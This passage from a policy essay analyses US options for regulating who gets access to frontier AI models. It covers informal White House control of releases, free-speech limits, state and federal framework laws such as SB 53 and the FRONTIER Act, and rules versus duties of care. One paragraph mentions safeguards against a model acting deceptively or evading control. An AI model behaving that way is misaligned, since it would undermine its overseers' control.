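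### Voluntary cooperation or licensing

Critics on the left and right describe the arrangement as licensing in disguise. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it, with no published rules and no appeal. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

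The Center's main worry is favouritism. Its example is a president who secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and denies it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the government's other dealings with Anthropic give the worry some basis. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". EFF, a digital rights group, argued in a court brief that the Pentagon was punishing an uncooperative company.

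The White House denies that it licenses anything. An official told CNBC that it does not "provide approvals for AI releases", and in July it said it had neither approved nor disapproved the launch of GPT-5.6. This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post at the end of the Anthropic dispute, which said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

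Others accept that the government was in effect controlling releases and think it was right to do so. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that this was the right thing for both the companies and the government given the situation, although the country should never have ended up there (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had complained in June, called the process "very productive" in July. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

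"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to two companies in June and July. Anthropic could not offer its models until Commerce relented, and OpenAI agreed to a limited launch just after watching that happen. There is less public evidence for the months since, partly because the framework is secret.

Unlike this kind of pressure, a legal duty to follow best practices would bind every company that met a published definition, whether or not it was on good terms with the president. Companies could read the duty in advance and contest it in court. By contrast, the June order expressly creates no enforceable rights, so a firm left off a partner list cannot use it to challenge its exclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part or the review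 is too short to find the risks.

The two approaches also differ in what the government controls. In June, officials decided who could have access to three particular models for a few weeks. An access duty would govern how a developer makes such decisions for all its models over many years, and it could also cover unjustified refusals. The informal approach is faster. Commerce acted three days after Fable's release, which ordinary rulemaking could not do, so a statute would probably need some emergency power alongside the duty. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

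### Whether access rules would restrict speech

Any US statute on access, federal or state, would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The usual starting point is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The government classed encryption software as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licence rule was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). They objected especially that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that no court checked their decisions.

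*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the court never issued a final decision on the point. The judges had also limited their reasoning to source code that people can read. Two other appeals courts soon agreed that code can be speech, but stressed that it also makes computers do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea in it. In such cases judges apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the government to have an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and not to burden much more speech than that purpose requires.

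These precedents don't fit model weights well. Nobody reads billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, so weights seem more like a machine than a text. But researchers do study them, and publishing them is one way to share scientific work. The long litigation over computer files for 3-D printed guns raised a similar question but didn't resolve it. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, the government argued that the constitutional claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the export of such files.

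Harvard Law Review notes that export regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and traces the exemption to First Amendment values. Anthropic might have used the exemption for Fable. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download seems to have an even stronger claim to it, so existing export powers are probably weakest against open-weight releases, which no one can undo.

Whether the law protects a hosted model's answers is a separate question. Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its outputs were protected informational materials, but the case ended before a judge considered this. In May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. Other judges may well disagree.

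An access law can survive a First Amendment challenge even if access to models involves speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred from the United States. The justices assumed that the statute burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and gave considerable weight to Congress's judgement about national security. Congress had identified a specific danger, China's ability to collect data on Americans. An access law backed by a comparable record would be in a stronger position than a letter with no stated reasons.

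How much risk a statute runs would therefore depend on the practice it required. A rule that hosting companies must test a less restricted version, verify who uses it and keep records would probably survive, since it regulates the handling of a dangerous capability. A licence to publish weights comes much closer to *Bernstein*. It would need narrow technical criteria, a deadline for the official decision, and quick access to a court. A rule that depended on a model's political opinions would almost certainly fail. Legislators should be careful with explanations, too. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and disinformation, on the ground that it compelled speech. A duty to explain refusals of access would be safer if it asked for facts about the company's own procedure. (Separately from free speech,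 any such statute has to give companies fair notice of what it demands.)

The First Amendment also limits informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had censored books merely by sending distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, because the distributors understood the implied threat. In 2024, the Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. An AI developer could use these cases to challenge government pressure to follow "voluntary" practices, but only if a court first accepted that releasing a model is speech.

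### What the states can do

While Congress is deadlocked, the states can legislate, and the White House has tried to discourage them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order cannot cancel a state law; only a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or the Constitution can do that. Axios reported that state lawmakers in both parties had no plans to stop, so the order's effect will depend on the courts. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the June 2026 order does not address state AI laws.

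The task force has no federal statute to cite, so its most obvious argument is that a state is interfering with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs. A state could probably require any developer that serves its residents to follow certain access practices, and a large developer might then find it simplest to follow them nationwide. A state would have a weaker case if it tried to decide which foreigners may use a model, because regulating foreign commerce is a federal power.

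Congress could change this at any time, but Duball reports that it is still at an impasse. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. A bill from Senator Ed Markey would stop the administration from spending federal money to carry out the December order. Duball also reports that state bills mostly concern chatbots and automated decisions, so few states are currently trying to regulate access.

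If Congress created a federal access duty, it would have to address preemption explicitly. It could set a minimum and let states add to it, or it could displace state rules on the same subject. If Congress displaced state rules with a weak duty, the country could end up with less protection than it has now. If Congress did not address preemption, companies and states would spend years in court over which state rules conflict with the federal one.

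### The legal basis in the EU, China and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the rules of its single market. It therefore applies to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based, but leaves national security to the member states. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. This covers access indirectly, because how a developer releases a model affects how dangerous it is. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it, and to require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, a protection that Anthropic largely lacked in June.

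China has something closer to a licence. Regulations from 2023, based on its cybersecurity and data laws, require a company to complete a security assessment and a registration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. They do not cover internal use or research. The rules mostly govern the content of model outputs, including political content, and have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, so they are a poor guide to regulating access by risk.

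South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is perhaps the most useful comparison for a legislature starting from nothing. The developer of a model trained with more than a set amount of computing must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The act leaves the computing threshold to a government decree and much of the detail to the science ministry, so officials can revise them without a new vote in parliament. The duty still comes from an elected legislature, and companies can read both the act and the decree.

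## Laws that make companies publish their own rules and follow them

Some legislatures require AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The statute lists the topics the rules must cover but leaves the company to write them, so legislators can regulate without first deciding what good practice is. The published document, called a frontier AI framework, sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach.

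### How a framework law works

California was the first state to pass such a law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Center Forward (2026) calls it the most comprehensive AI regulation in any US state at the time. The law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model, and how it secures unreleased weights.

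SB 53's most important requirement is that developers comply with their own frameworks. A developer that broke its own safety policy used to risk little more than embarrassment, but now California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The developer must also review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

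New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the prohibition and largely follows California's requirement that developers publish a framework and follow it. The sponsors of a federal bill list Illinois's SB 315 alongside the California and New York laws as a closely related statute.

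### The FRONTIER Act

That federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws.

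Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would stop states from creating new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this preemption had no end date. In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models.

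Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious frontier bills in Congress as of December 4, and note that none overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally attached to the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. By contrast, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would require models to meet government-set safety standards.

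The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in detail how a federal framework duty could work. Section 4 repeats California's key verbs and would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The section lists nine topics, and the closest to access is how the developer decides "whether to deploy" a model and whether to use it internally. None covers who may use a model or how the developer should vet them.

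Other parts of the July bill deal more directly with access. Developers would have to publish a report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and the bill's examples of a substantial modification include offering a new fine-tuning capability and releasing weights. So a developer that had offered a model only through a chat window would have to report again if it released the weights, even if the model had not changed. The report would have to include any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model and the results of the risk assessments. A developer could delay publication while it offered the model only under confidentiality terms for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department. This exception would suit a scheme like Project Glasswing.

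### Describing, considering and adopting best practice

A law can mention best practice without requiring anyone to follow it. For example, if checking customers' identities is an accepted practice for models with dangerous hacking abilities, a legislature could require companies to describe what checks they do, if any, to consider checking identities, or to actually check them.

| Duty | What the company must do about identity checks | Can it comply without checking anyone? |
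|---|---|---|
| Describe | State publicly whether and how it checks | Yes, if it says so |
| Consider | Examine the accepted methods and give reasons for its choice | Yes, if it records a reason for rejecting them |
| Adopt | Check identities by an accepted method | No |

California's law is one of the weaker ones. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating" national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York's final text has a similar provision. A developer could probably satisfy either requirement by writing that it reviews industry practice each year and uses whatever suits its models.

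The July FRONTIER text is slightly firmer. It requires the framework to include "information relating to how such developer carries out" the incorporation of "widely-accepted" best practices. A developer can't easily explain how it carries out something it doesn't do, so a government lawyer could argue that the developer must incorporate at least some of these practices. But the developer would still choose which ones and how many.

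The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan makes the clause sound stronger than it is. It describes the framework itself as "incorporating" widely accepted best practices, which suggests that companies must adopt them. But courts apply the words of a statute before those of a summary. If the sponsors want companies to adopt these practices, they need to write that a framework "shall incorporate" them.

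The July text imposes stronger duties elsewhere. Outside auditors must carry out their work "consistent with" generally accepted auditing best practices, which is a duty to adopt them. The Commerce official who sets minimum requirements for certain safety assessments must do so "taking into account" relevant best practices, which is a duty to consider them. The developers need only provide information. Judges usually assume that different words in the same statute mean different things, so a court would be unlikely to read the auditors' duty into the developers' clause.

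The bill also doesn't specify who decides which practices are widely accepted. The June draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, develop voluntary best practices for AI security, according to a separate summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill has no such section. This might not matter for identity checks, since the leading companies already do them. But developers openly disagree about releasing frontier weights, so there may be no widely accepted practice to describe.

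A law that requires a company to describe its practices can still have some force if it also requires the company to follow them. If a developer writes in its framework that it verifies every customer for a certain model, it must do so until it changes the framework. In effect, the company decides how much of best practice it is legally required to follow.

### A rule on who gets a dangerous model

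Suppose a developer's framework requires that any model reaching its threshold for dangerous hacking ability go only to organisations the developer has vetted, which is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The developer then builds a model that reaches the threshold.

In the simplest case, the developer ignores its own rule. For example, a sales team rushing to close a deal gives a reseller access without vetting it. This failure to comply with the developer's framework would breach both SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text. The government only has to show that the developer broke its rule, not that anyone used the model for an attack or that vetting was a sensible precaution. If the developer also told the public that it was following its framework, it may have made a false statement under SB 53. The federal text's ban on false statements is narrower, covering only knowing falsehoods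 in the reports that accompany a release.

It is less clear whether the developer has broken its rule if the reseller passed the vetting with forged papers. The developer did vet the reseller, so it has probably kept to the wording of the rule. If an outsider gets in through a contractor's account, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview, the model has reached someone the developer never vetted, although the developer did not choose to give them access. A lawyer would advise the developer to avoid such disputes by promising only to "take steps to vet" organisations. Under the July text, the developer might not have to report the incident, because the relevant definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights but not unauthorised use of a hosted model.

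Next, suppose the developer weakens the rule by replacing "organisations that we have vetted" with "organisations that have registered with us", and doesn't explain why. This is very likely a material change, so the developer breaks the law if it doesn't publish a justification within 30 days. But it could lawfully make the same change by publishing a paragraph saying that its rivals have become less strict. Nobody has to approve the justification, and neither law sets a standard for it.

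The 30 days also start when the rule changes, so the explanation can come afterward. This may be tolerable for a hosted model, since the developer can restore the old rule if there is an outcry. But if the change allowed anyone to download the weights, the explanation could come a month after it was too late to stop the release. The July bill partly deals with this, because releasing weights can count as a substantial modification. The developer would then have to publish its report on the model by the day of the release, but it could wait until that day, which would leave outsiders no time to object.

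A developer can weaken its rule even less visibly by changing how its staff apply it without changing the text. For example, staff might once have vetted applicants by reviewing their accreditations and client references, but now only look at their websites. A regulator would have to show that the new practice no longer counts as "vetting", a term the developer chose.

In the last case, the developer never wrote a rule on access. Its framework covers all the listed topics, and under deployment the developer explains that a senior committee reviews test results before each launch. The committee approves the model, and the developer offers it to anyone with a credit card. The developer has written, published and followed its framework, so it has probably broken neither law. California requires it to describe how it applies safeguards to reduce risk, but it could list filters and monitoring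 instead of customer vetting. The July text would at least make it disclose the restrictions on the model, "if any", so customers and journalists would learn that there were none.

These laws have a slightly perverse result, because a developer that breaks its own careful rule once has violated the law, while one that never restricted access has not.

These laws also address only the danger of too much access. A framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the July bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer could deny access to every independent researcher who applied and still comply fully. A framework also doesn't have to include rules against ordinary fraud or small-scale hacking.

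### Why legislators like this form

A framework law is easy to write and fairly easy to obey. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks, which California could build on. Legislators did not have to decide how to vet a security firm or when a model is dangerous enough to require vetting. A developer with no written rules now has to write some, and outsiders can compare them with its competitors' rules.

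This kind of law also lets companies update their rules without waiting for the legislature. A company that wants to tighten a login rule, as Anthropic is about to do, can rewrite its framework and, if the change is material, explain it within a month.

Perhaps the best argument for these laws is that companies know things that regulators don't. OpenAI's tests showed how much more hacking work its specialised cyber model would do than its public one. A developer with those results can write a rule for the more dangerous model only, while an official who hadn't seen them might restrict both models or neither. The Foundation for American Innovation accused the government of informal licensing in June, but in July it called the FRONTIER Act unusually promising because the bill's duties are public and developers keep much of the initiative.

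### Setting one's own bar

One objection is that companies decide how much to demand of themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July bill leaves the developer to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of deploying a high-risk model, even though the developer has a strong incentive to release it. The group acknowledged that the government could halt a deployment, but thought the company should not make the initial decision alone.

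A framework law can also discourage precise rules. Suppose two developers vet their customers in the same way, but one has promised to obtain "a government identity document and proof of two certified testers" and the other has promised "appropriate vetting". If each accepts a customer with only one certified tester, the first has broken the law and the second almost certainly has not. A competent lawyer would therefore suggest deleting such details before a developer publishes its rules.

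The first public dispute over SB 53 was about unclear wording in rules that a company had written for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against the model acting deceptively or evading control, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do, and that it was confident it had complied.

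One dispute can't show that developers make their frameworks vague on purpose. A more orderly way to limit legal exposure is to keep legal compliance and wider safety promises in separate documents, as OpenAI does. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one. Companies have good reasons to do this, such as showing regulators which document to enforce, but it also lets them keep their more ambitious promises where the framework duty may not reach them.

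Access rules seem especially likely to be left out of a company's published framework. Anthropic keeps its detailed criteria for security professionals on a programme page, which it can edit at any time. SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to move them into its framework, and the prospect of penalties for breaking the framework gives it a reason not to.

Since 2004, California has similarly required commercial websites that collect personal information from its residents to post a privacy policy and follow it. The law got companies to publish policies that the state could enforce, but it left them free to reserve very broad rights over people's data, and many did. There is no obvious reason why AI developers would behave differently if the law gave them the same freedom.

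### Letting government set minimum contents

The usual reply is that government can limit this freedom by specifying what a framework must contain. Section 3 of the July text would require a new Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The requirements would have to cover every topic in section 4, and the Under Secretary would review them at least yearly.

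Minimum requirements could force companies to answer specific questions about access. For example, a regulation could require every framework to state which groups may query, fine-tune or download each dangerous model, what evidence of identity and purpose they must provide, and when the developer will withdraw access. Instead of saying nothing, the developer in the last case above would have to write that anyone with a credit card could use the model, and most companies would probably rather write a better rule. The regulation could also rule out vague answers such as "appropriate vetting" by requiring enough precision for an outsider to notice when a company departs from its policy, which is the test that Kembery and Reed proposed for company policies.

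But a company can answer every question and still set weak rules for itself. To prevent this, the regulation would have to dictate some of the answers, for example by requiring companies to verify the identity of every user of a model above the threshold. Officials would then need to know which practices are right, because the law would require companies to adopt them and not just describe their own.

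It is unclear how far section 3 would let them go. "Minimum requirements" could cover both jobs, but the sponsors describe the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as narrow, and section 4 does not list customer vetting among its topics. A developer could argue in court that a vetting rule went beyond the statute. Federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws in 2024, so the developer would have a reasonable chance of winning. Adding access to the topics in section 4 would remove most of this risk.

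The July text also has a drafting gap. The sponsors' summary describes frameworks as conforming to the section 3 minimums, but section 4 does not explicitly require this. The fines in section 4 apply to a developer that "violates this section". A developer with a substandard framework could argue that it had complied with section 4 and that section 3 carried no penalty. A court might well reject this argument, since it would make the minimum requirements almost pointless. Adding a clause to section 4 that requires frameworks to meet the section 3 minimums would close the gap.

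The bill's timetable depends on an office that does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, yet gives the holder several sets of regulations to write in the first 180 days. Companies would have to publish their frameworks within about a year of enactment, whether or not the minimums were ready. If the office were late, companies would decide what went into the first frameworks, and officials would then be asking them to tighten rules they had already published.

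If developers had to publish precise vetting criteria, fraudsters could use them to prepare their applications. The July text lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect its safeguards, if it explains the redaction and sends the Under Secretary a complete copy. Developers would therefore have less excuse for writing vague rules on safety grounds. But an applicant rejected under redacted criteria could not tell whether the developer had followed them.

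Even with these faults, minimum requirements would be much better than the way officials controlled access in June, because the Under Secretary would have to publish a draft, take comments and defend the final version in court if a company sued. It is harder to decide how detailed the requirements should be. A detailed rule on vetting is easy to enforce and leaves less room for argument than a general one, but it goes out of date sooner.

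## Precise rules or a general duty of care

A legislature that wants developers to be careful about who uses a dangerous model could write a precise rule, such as "check a government identity document before granting access", or impose a general duty, such as "take reasonable care over who gets access". A company knows what the precise rule requires, but it has to guess what counts as reasonable care, and it learns whether it guessed correctly only if a regulator or court later examines its decision.

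A precise rule can go out of date quickly, as one on login methods would. Companies can also obey a rule without achieving its purpose. For example, a developer could confirm that a reseller's papers are genuine, then watch the reseller open thousands of accounts and do nothing, because the rule required only the check. A general duty of care would probably cover this case, since few judges would consider the developer's inaction reasonable.

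### When a precise rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of precise rules and general duties, which it calls standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because officials have to work out the right answer in advance. General duties usually cost more to use, because each company needs advice on what the duty requires and each court has to work out the answer again. A rule therefore costs less overall when the same question comes up often enough for these savings to exceed the extra cost of creating the rule.

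Suppose, for illustration, that a precise rule on identity checks costs the government $2 million more to write than a general duty. Each time a developer opens a model to a new group of users, it pays lawyers $50,000 for advice under the general duty and $10,000 under the rule. The rule saves $40,000 per decision, so it makes up its extra cost after 50 decisions. If each developer makes four such decisions a year, whether the rule saves money overall depends mostly on how many developers the law covers and how long the rule stays current.

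| Developers covered | Years before the rule is out of date | Decisions | Saved on advice | Gain or loss after drafting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 24 | $0.96 million | Loss of $1.04 million |
| 6 | 3 | 72 | $2.88 million | Gain of $0.88 million |
| 50 | 1 | 200 | $8 million | Gain of $6 million |

Frontier AI looks most like the first row, with few companies and fast-changing practice. But some access questions come up far more often than others. Programmes like Daybreak vet so many applicants that a rule on how to check them would apply constantly. A rule on how long to wait between the stages of a release might apply a few times a year, and the right wait could differ each time.

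The table leaves out the other half of Kaplow's analysis, the effect on behaviour. Companies are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what a rule means for them than when a court will decide its meaning later. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that people who can't tell where the legal line is may take too much care, to stay well clear of it, or too little, because they might escape liability anyway. A company that took too much care over access would turn away honest applicants.

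Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. "Check everyone's identity" is precise but crude, since it treats a student asking for help with an essay like a firm that develops exploits. Legislators could fix that with a more detailed rule that covers only certain models and uses. So a rule's bluntness is not, by itself, a reason to prefer a general duty.

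The case for setting requirements in advance is much stronger for releases that a developer can't undo, such as open weights, even if the rule is expensive to write and few companies ever use it. A developer that carelessly gives a customer access to a hosted model can cut the customer off without waiting two years for a court to rule. If it carelessly publishes the model's weights, people will have made copies that nobody can recall by the time of the ruling.

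### Starting general and becoming specific

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) applied this debate to advanced AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They treat principles and rules as two ends of a scale, and expect the right point on it to differ between requirements and to change over time. They advise policymakers to start by requiring developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators closely supervise how developers do so, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as officials learned what works.

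The paper states the assumptions behind this advice: the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. In 2026 these assumptions hold better for some access practices than for others. Identity checks, record-keeping and secure logins are no longer very new, so by the paper's reasoning they may be ready for precise rules. Nobody yet knows how to judge what an applicant will do with a model, or when it is safe to publish frontier weights.

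Close supervision is the harder condition to meet in the United States. Without it, each company decides for itself what a principle means, which is also the weakness of the framework laws. Congress has not yet created the office that would supervise developers under the FRONTIER Act, and inexperienced staff would have trouble telling a thoughtful interpretation of "reasonable care" from a self-serving one.

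The states have also found general duties hard to enact. In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. New York dropped the "unreasonable risk" test from its RAISE Act, and both states enacted framework laws instead.

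### The duty of care discussed in the Senate

In September 2026 a general duty briefly seemed likely to become the main federal proposal. Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

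According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), a bill negotiated in the US Senate would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, and given the government some power to block releases. These details come from congressional aides and lobbyists, because the negotiators published no text.

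A second Reuters story, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), described how officials would check compliance. Under the plan, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

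Courts normally consider a duty of care after someone has been harmed, and the injured side has to show carelessness. The power to demand proof would have let the secretary ask a developer to justify its vetting before anything went wrong. This would make up for some of the slowness of a general duty, but only if the secretary asked in time and had staff who could judge the answer. The reports do not explain what would have happened if the secretary found the proof inadequate.

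It is also unclear whether the duty would have covered access. A duty to design a safe product most naturally applies to the model and its filters. A government lawyer could argue that customer vetting is part of the design of a service like Daybreak, but a developer could reply that choosing customers is a sales decision. A legislature that wanted a general duty to cover access would do better to mention "who gets access, and on what conditions".

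The talks almost immediately ran into disputes over how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) reported on September 11 in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities, a much more specific requirement than reasonable care. On September 14, President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which Rozen took as an indication that Trump wouldn't sign new rules. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told them that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill and that his committee could not take it up until after the November election.

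Democrats then won both chambers, so they will set the agenda from January. In a letter to the two rivals for Senate majority leader, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) called for "clear rules of the road" and stronger third-party evaluation. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, one of the rivals, replied with a plan to require independent evaluation and hold developers liable for the risks they create. Neither proposal settles whether developers would have to follow precise rules or a general duty of care. A duty of care could return, since many senators favour one in other fields. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that a House package on children's online safety lacks Senate support largely because it has no such duty. Any bill would still need Trump's signature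 or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Whether a court would enforce a general duty

The best American evidence on enforcement comes from data security. No general federal statute tells companies how to secure their customers' data, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, relies on a ban on "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

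In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times and took the payment details of more than 619,000 people. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls where it should have. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what level of security the law required. It was invoking fair notice, the constitutional principle that the government must make clear what the law forbids before punishing anyone.

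In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the objection. The judges held that the ban on unfair practices could cover poor data security. Because this was a civil law on business conduct, it was enough that Wyndham could foresee that a court might find its security inadequate after weighing the likely harm against the cost of better protection. The judges thought this should have been very clear to Wyndham after the second break-in. They also noted that a non-binding FTC guide from 2007 had advised against many of the practices at issue. The court did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, and the company settled a few months later.

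A general access duty would probably survive the same objection in an obvious case, such as a developer that kept selling to a reseller after two rounds of misuse. A developer that accepted a convincing forgery the first time anyone tried one could argue much more plausibly that it had no warning. Official guidance on vetting, even if voluntary, would weaken that argument. However, courts would expect the law to be clearer if it carried criminal penalties.

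The FTC did worse in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee at LabMD, a small laboratory that tested for cancer, installed file-sharing software on a work computer and exposed a file with personal information on 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but set the order aside as unenforceable because it didn't tell the company to do, or stop doing, anything specific.

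The judges illustrated the problem by imagining that the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme included a precaution LabMD had not taken. LabMD's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would help the judge choose between them. A judge who sided with the FTC would in effect add a new requirement to the order after the fact.

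The *LabMD* ruling concerns the wording of an order, not of a statute, and it binds courts in only three states. It still suggests that a regulator can use a general duty to show that a company did wrong but needs precise language to tell the company what to do next. The FTC seems to have drawn this lesson, since it announced in early 2020 that its data-security orders had become more specific, with requirements such as staff training and encryption. Similarly, a commerce secretary who found a developer's vetting inadequate could not safely order it to "take reasonable steps". An order to check the identity of every user of a named model by a certain date would be much easier to enforce. A general duty would therefore produce precise rules anyway, one company at a time, and other developers would read the orders to work out what the regulator expected of them.

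Litigating a general duty of care takes a long time. An outside firm found LabMD's file in 2008, the FTC filed its complaint in 2013, and the appeals court ruled in 2018, more than four years after LabMD stopped testing. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a court might still be deciding who should have had access to a model long after people had stopped using it.

### Industry custom as evidence of care

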